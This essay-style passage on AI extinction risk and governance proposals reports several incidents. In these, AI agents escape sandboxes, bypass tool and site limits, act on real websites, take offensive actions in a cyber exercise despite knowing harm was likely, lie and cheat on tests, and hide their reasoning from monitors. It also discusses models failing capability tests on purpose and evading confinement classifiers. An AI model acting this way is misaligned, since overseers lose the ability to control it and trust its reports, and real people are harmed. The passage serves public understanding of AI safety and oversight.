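How people are selected for a survey can greatly change the answer. Before hearing the speakers, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers, and their median answer was around 50%. In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving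 systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Neither of these last two results gives a probability, and a researcher who thought the risk was 2% might reasonably want to slow down.

Most experts also have more immediate worries than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 27%, and the concentration of power came second, at 24%. Concentration of power is closer to Tegmark's controllers than to his conquerors.

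*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. Their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because the models presumably learned from many of the same articles about what human experts think.

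### Why the sceptics are not persuaded

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, calls every such number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from a long-running podcast, including LeCun's, into their premises. LeCun expects people to develop AI gradually and fix problems as they appear. He argues that new ideas spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as clever, to block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

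In the future LeCun describes, a lone Prometheus would face millions of other AIs that are nearly as good. That is a serious objection to any scenario in which one system leaps ahead within days. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the AIs make a deal with each other, because other AIs offer no protection if they share the goals of the AI they are meant to stop.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complicated software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and people might not recover from even one failure. LeCun would presumably answer that people make complicated things safe by repairing them, as they did with aircraft, which never had to be perfect. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about what AI can do now and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable,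 but disagree about how quickly new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on how slowly organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new AI ability may take decades to move from the laboratory to transforming the economy, because companies have to reorganise and regulators are careful wherever mistakes can kill. They also argue that intelligence doesn't bring power unless people give a system power or fail to stop it from taking some, so they recommend limiting and monitoring what AI can control. They don't find the paperclip story convincing, because an AI that took its orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anybody trusted it with a big one.

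Bostrom's treacherous turn is the obvious reply to that last point, since a deceptive AI would do the small jobs perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for and reduce. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute their argument about speed, because proving a theorem doesn't require building a factory or getting a regulator's permission. The speed at which people give AI control over power grids, hospitals and weapons would be better evidence, and it depends on people's choices as well as AI's abilities.

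They had also argued, in a 2024 essay, that governments shouldn't base policy on extinction probabilities at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no such theory to calculate from, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as percentages. This is a good reason not to care about the difference between 5% and 10%. But it doesn't make the risk zero, and a government that ignores the numbers still has to decide whether to allow the next system. Carlsmith thought such decisions were bets on the future whether or not anybody wrote down the odds.

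Some kinds of evidence may settle more than further argument would. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which sceptical and worried forecasters looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The worried group mostly named progress in alignment research. The sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies, or would seek power in harmful ways in tests. The two groups disagreed less about the distant future than about the near term, so part of their disagreement is about when the danger will come.

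## From 2025: strong models that are hard to contain, and proposals to limit them

The sceptical forecasters wanted to see whether AI would seek power harmfully in tests. In 2026 AI companies reported a lot of misbehaviour from their strongest models, but none of it was an attempt to seize power.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in early 2026, broadly summarises the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to the advisory panel. The report defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This covers the conqueror scenario, but also futures in which everyone survives. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible,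 according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with what developers, users or society want.

To escape human control for good, an AI would have to avoid oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from intervening. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of these abilities in the systems of the time, but not at the level needed for loss of control. They also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

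The assessment dates from February, and by November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the part about missing abilities may be out of date. But a model can be brilliant at mathematics and still be unable to hide from its makers for six months.

### Confinement as a daily routine

The Omegas kept Prometheus in a room with no internet connection. Real companies usually test models in sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company guards its sandboxes with a classifier, a program that monitors what the model tries to do. If the model probes aggressively for a way out, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

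This partly answers Wiener's worry about machines that act faster than people can follow, because the classifier is also a machine. But it can block only what it recognises, so a much cleverer model might escape in a way the classifier doesn't detect.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of recent internal tests. Where staff had used the company's sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. They did find that models had exploited mistakes in how people set up some sandboxes, though without compromising anything outside. Theorists had mostly asked whether a superintelligence could escape a well-built box, but badly built boxes are a more ordinary problem, and an AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to exploit them.

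OpenAI had a more serious failure. In September, it temporarily halted work on its strongest models after an agent escaped a training sandbox, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This was a breakout in the same sense as Prometheus's, so breakouts no longer happen only in stories. It was nothing like a conquest, though, because the company could still stop its models. A conqueror would need enough power to prevent that and a reason to remove people.

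### Real websites and real people

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of smaller lapses, in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed restricted data, or got around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified the agencies and said the real-world impact was minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

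These lapses support one part of the argument for the conqueror scenario. Omohundro's chess robot treats its off switch as an obstacle because its goal gives no weight to what people want, and Claude sometimes treated a restriction as a problem to solve. However, trying to finish an assigned task could explain Claude's behavior without a secret goal, and filling in a form improperly is a much smaller act than acquiring a factory.

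Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

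One innocent explanation is that the model thought everything it could reach was part of the simulation. Anthropic tested this in its study of the earlier incidents by editing a record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and took offensive actions anyway. That is probably the most worrying result of the year, because the model did not lack information. But Anthropic also reported that in the original incidents the models never stopped working on the exercises and sometimes tried to end the task. Each acted alone, and none tried to hide the evidence. The AIs in *AI 2027*, by contrast, pursue their own goals, make deals with each other and hide what they are doing.

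Anthropic was assessing its own product, so it had a reason to favour the milder interpretation. It published one of the records so that others could check its analysis, and an independent report appeared alongside its account of the British test.

### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back with anyone (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cited a Wall Street Journal report, added that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help.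 That independence would make it both more useful and harder to supervise.

The episode is relevant to Bostrom's treacherous turn. GPT-6.1 Astra looks like one of the clumsy deceivers that gradual progress should produce, and the warning worked, since OpenAI gave up a product in response. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the deception was part of a longer plan.

But a company can only shelve the models that fail its tests. If the tests catch nine deceptive models out of ten, the tenth goes on sale, and its makers think it is honest. When engineers retrain a model until the tests find no more deception, they can't tell from those tests alone whether they have removed the deception or made the model better at hiding it.

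### Keeping the strongest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and in internal tests they have been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

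Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. The first is *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it passes a test. More capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. The second is that researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning, and some have given misleading accounts of it.

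The sources are anonymous, and frightened people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Mills also writes that the internal models have not yet surpassed people in virtually every field, so they aren't superintelligences. Still, an employee who says "we can't control this" is describing an experience, which is better evidence than a philosopher's prediction.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

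That last reply matters because some people see internal use as the solution. A company would keep its best AI to itself and sell products based on the AI's work in science, mathematics and business. This closely resembles the Omegas' business plan, and it would bring the enslaved-god scenario nearer without anyone choosing it. The public would be safer from misuse by customers, but outsiders would know less about what the model could do or how its owners were using it. Davidson and colleagues' warning about a few people with sole access to the strongest AI would then apply to ordinary companies that had only meant to be careful.

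### Five ways to avoid both outcomes

The main proposals differ in how much they would allow people to build.

| Proposal | What people could build | Effect on the enslaved-god scenario | Effect on the conqueror scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | Any AI whose actions pass a mathematical check | Makes confinement stronger | Blocks the kinds of harm that people have managed to define |
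| Narrow tools | AI that is excellent at particular jobs | Provides some of the inventions without the prisoner | Leaves no AI with the range of abilities a takeover needs |
| Prohibition | No superintelligence until certain conditions are met | Rules it out for now | Rules it out for now, if everyone complies |
| Pacing | Stronger and stronger AI, with tests and delays | Gives outsiders some say over the controllers | Gives people time to notice early failures |
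| Capability limits | AI up to an agreed distance above people | Keeps the "god" fairly small | Keeps people able to monitor it |

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AI. People would write down exactly what a system must never do. Before acting, the AI would have to supply a proof that its action obeyed these rules, and a simple program would check the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one written out in full is mechanical, so a small program that people understand could check the work of an AI that nobody understands.

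This avoids the halting problem, at the price of blocking some harmless actions that arrive without a proof.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects the objections. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove much about an AI in the real world, and noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories. Very complex systems may also be beyond any useful proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach partly answers these objections, because people can prove things about the barrier instead of the AI. An engineer can prove that a lock opens only for the right code without knowing anything about the burglar, but the proof still assumes that nobody cuts through the door.

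They expected AI to make proofs much easier to find, and the mathematics of 2026 supports that expectation. Deciding what to prove hasn't become easier to the same extent. A computer can check the statement "This program never sends data to the network", but not "This invention will not lead to anyone's death". The method would therefore help most with securing the box that contains an AI, and least with judging the designs that come out of it.

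### Tools, or nothing for now

A second approach is to avoid building one machine that does everything. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but can't make plans, so it couldn't plan a takeover. Aguirre favours AI that lacks at least one of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. People could have a highly intelligent system that does only one job, or a broad assistant that waits for instructions. They would get many of the benefits of an enslaved god without having to keep any AI confined.

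Somebody still has to choose the tools, combine their results and decide what to do next. People do this slowly, so a company that gives the job to a general AI has an advantage over every company that still uses people. Vinge saw in 1993 that competition would favour the less restricted machine. Supporters of tools can reply that this is a reason to make rules, since competition would also favour cars without brakes if they were cheaper and nobody checked. But such rules would need a test for when a collection of tools has become a general agent, and companies would have an incentive to stay just below the threshold.

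In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio were among those who signed. If everybody complied, neither scenario could happen while the ban lasted, and the decision to end it wouldn't be left to a few companies. The statement is very short and includes nothing about enforcement.

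In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the usual objection to a ban. He wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The point about authoritarian powers is a good argument against a ban in one country. It is much weaker against a treaty that includes the United States and China, which a serious prohibition would need. People could also keep using the AI they already have, so they would lose only the benefits of going further.

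Enforcement would probably mean limiting the size of training runs and tracking the chips. Better training methods would gradually undermine such a limit. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the limit is 10<sup>25</sup>, and new methods cut the requirement to a third every year. The model fits under the limit after a little over four years:

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2$$

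Governments could keep lowering the limit, or they could restrict research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research begins to resemble the surveillance state in Tegmark's 1984 scenario. A ban on one type of research needn't lead to that, but its designers would have to explain how they would look for secret research without watching everybody.

### A wait between generations

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer and that work on the risks needed time to catch up. His November plan, in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would write this approach into law. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60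 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait is meant to slow an intelligence explosion. A company that had to pause for 60 to 90 days at every step could go through only four to six generations a year, however fast its AI worked. Prometheus went from its first version to version 10.0 in a day. Nine such waits would have stretched that to between about a year and a half and two and a quarter years, even if the redesigning took no time. The rule also slows fast developers more than slow ones, since a company that needs a year per generation would hardly be affected.

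How much the wait helps depends on what people do during it. Ninety days of testing could expose a model that deceives clumsily, like GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that can recognise every test would only have to behave well for 90 days. "Much stronger" also needs a definition, or companies could avoid the wait by taking many small steps. The outside evaluators might help prevent the enslaved-god scenario too, since they would know something about what the owners were doing with their strongest systems.

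Dave Karpf made the main political objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that is ahead can benefit from rules that preserve the current ranking, even if its leader sincerely believes in those rules.

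The November plan partly meets this objection by giving the government the power to block training. Amodei would still have had a large part in designing the rules for his own company. But if governments ignored every proposal that suited its author, they would also have to ignore the companies that oppose regulation.

Amodei also argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether anything makes them hold one back. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, people's estimates of the risk of extinction are partly guesses about whether anyone will adopt a plan like his.

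### A limit on the gap

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limiting AI by its *capability gap*, or how far it exceeds the people who oversee it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that building smarter AI must continue, but that there are reasons to limit how far a superintelligence surpasses people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

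Of the five proposals, this one addresses the enslaved-god scenario most directly, because it allows that people may build the god and would limit how powerful it is. Under the rating formula from the oversight games, a guard rated even slightly below the AI loses more often than not. A limit would therefore have to give people an advantage in oversight, not just reduce their disadvantage.

The educator Stephen Downes criticized the proposal in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), calling it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that moves whenever companies think they are ready may never stop them. As Constantin reports, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the rules. They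 do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If Axios's sources are right about models that hide their reasoning, OpenAI may already be close to that limit. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

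In a podcast interview broadcast on 6 December, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman said he wasn't very confident that humanity would avoid serious trouble if people set AI to improve itself without restriction now. He described himself as naturally in favour of faster technology and said he had reached this conclusion with regret. He also criticised his industry for seeming to offer people wealth in exchange for their freedom and their ability to shape the future, as if they should be content to be happy pets, an offer much like that of Tegmark's zookeeper and benevolent dictator.

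The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman wanted laboratories to agree on common limits to how fast AI can improve itself. Such limits would give people time to react, but an AI that improves slowly can still become a superintelligence eventually, just as one that improves quickly can stop at a modest level. People probably also need a cap on how capable AI becomes, to keep them from facing something they can't oversee.

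### What would the limit measure?

People can enforce a limit only if they know when a model reaches it. A week before the proposal, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure called perplexity. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that many people in the industry were alarmed at the time by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research.

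*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

For four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might score 3 on the same passage, and a perfect one would score 1.

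The measure is a single number that anyone with access to a model's probabilities can calculate. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable, and a company could improve its models in ways the score doesn't show.

Reinforcement learning is the clearest example. It can teach a model to work through a long problem, use a computer and correct its own mistakes without necessarily making it better at guessing the next word of a newspaper article. Two models with a perplexity of 4 could therefore differ enormously in what they can do. A limit on perplexity might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Axios's sources associate with cheating, because it would let them improve their models without getting closer to the limit.

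Testing what models can do would avoid this problem but has other problems. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules that depends partly on whether AI causes a "generational" improvement in models. The rules don't define a generation in a way that outsiders can measure, and the company decides whether it has crossed the line. The post proposes using METR's *time horizon* instead, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Development would stop when an independent body measured a time horizon of two months.

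That is a much clearer rule, but it would still miss a model that deliberately failed the longer tasks, and a model that knew about the rule might have a reason to do so. Tests of ability usually make it hard for a model to seem more capable than it is, but they don't stop it from doing badly on purpose.

### Why agreement is difficult

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors and may not survive to set an example. Many employees seem to want a way out of this dilemma. In July, 1,134 people at AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

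A private agreement between the companies could get them into trouble under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A joint promise not to sell better products until next year could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

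However, companies are generally free to ask for a law together, even one that would reduce competition between them. If Congress ordered every laboratory to wait 90 days, they could all obey without making any agreement. This favours Amodei's approach over limits agreed among the laboratories. A company could also adopt a limit alone, but that would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused his company of hype and of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping regulation to suit the businesses it is supposed to control. The public is more receptive to regulation, at least in principle. Three-quarters of the Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted strong regulation, though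 they might still distrust a particular plan from the head of an AI company.

Even a good American law would leave other countries free to continue. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. States would need a way to check on each other, because one that secretly continued could gain the decisive advantage that the others had given up. Models are harder to monitor than missiles, which satellites can count, because a model is a file that fits on a few disks and a training run looks much like other data-centre work. Inspectors could monitor chips more easily, at least while dangerous training still requires many of them.
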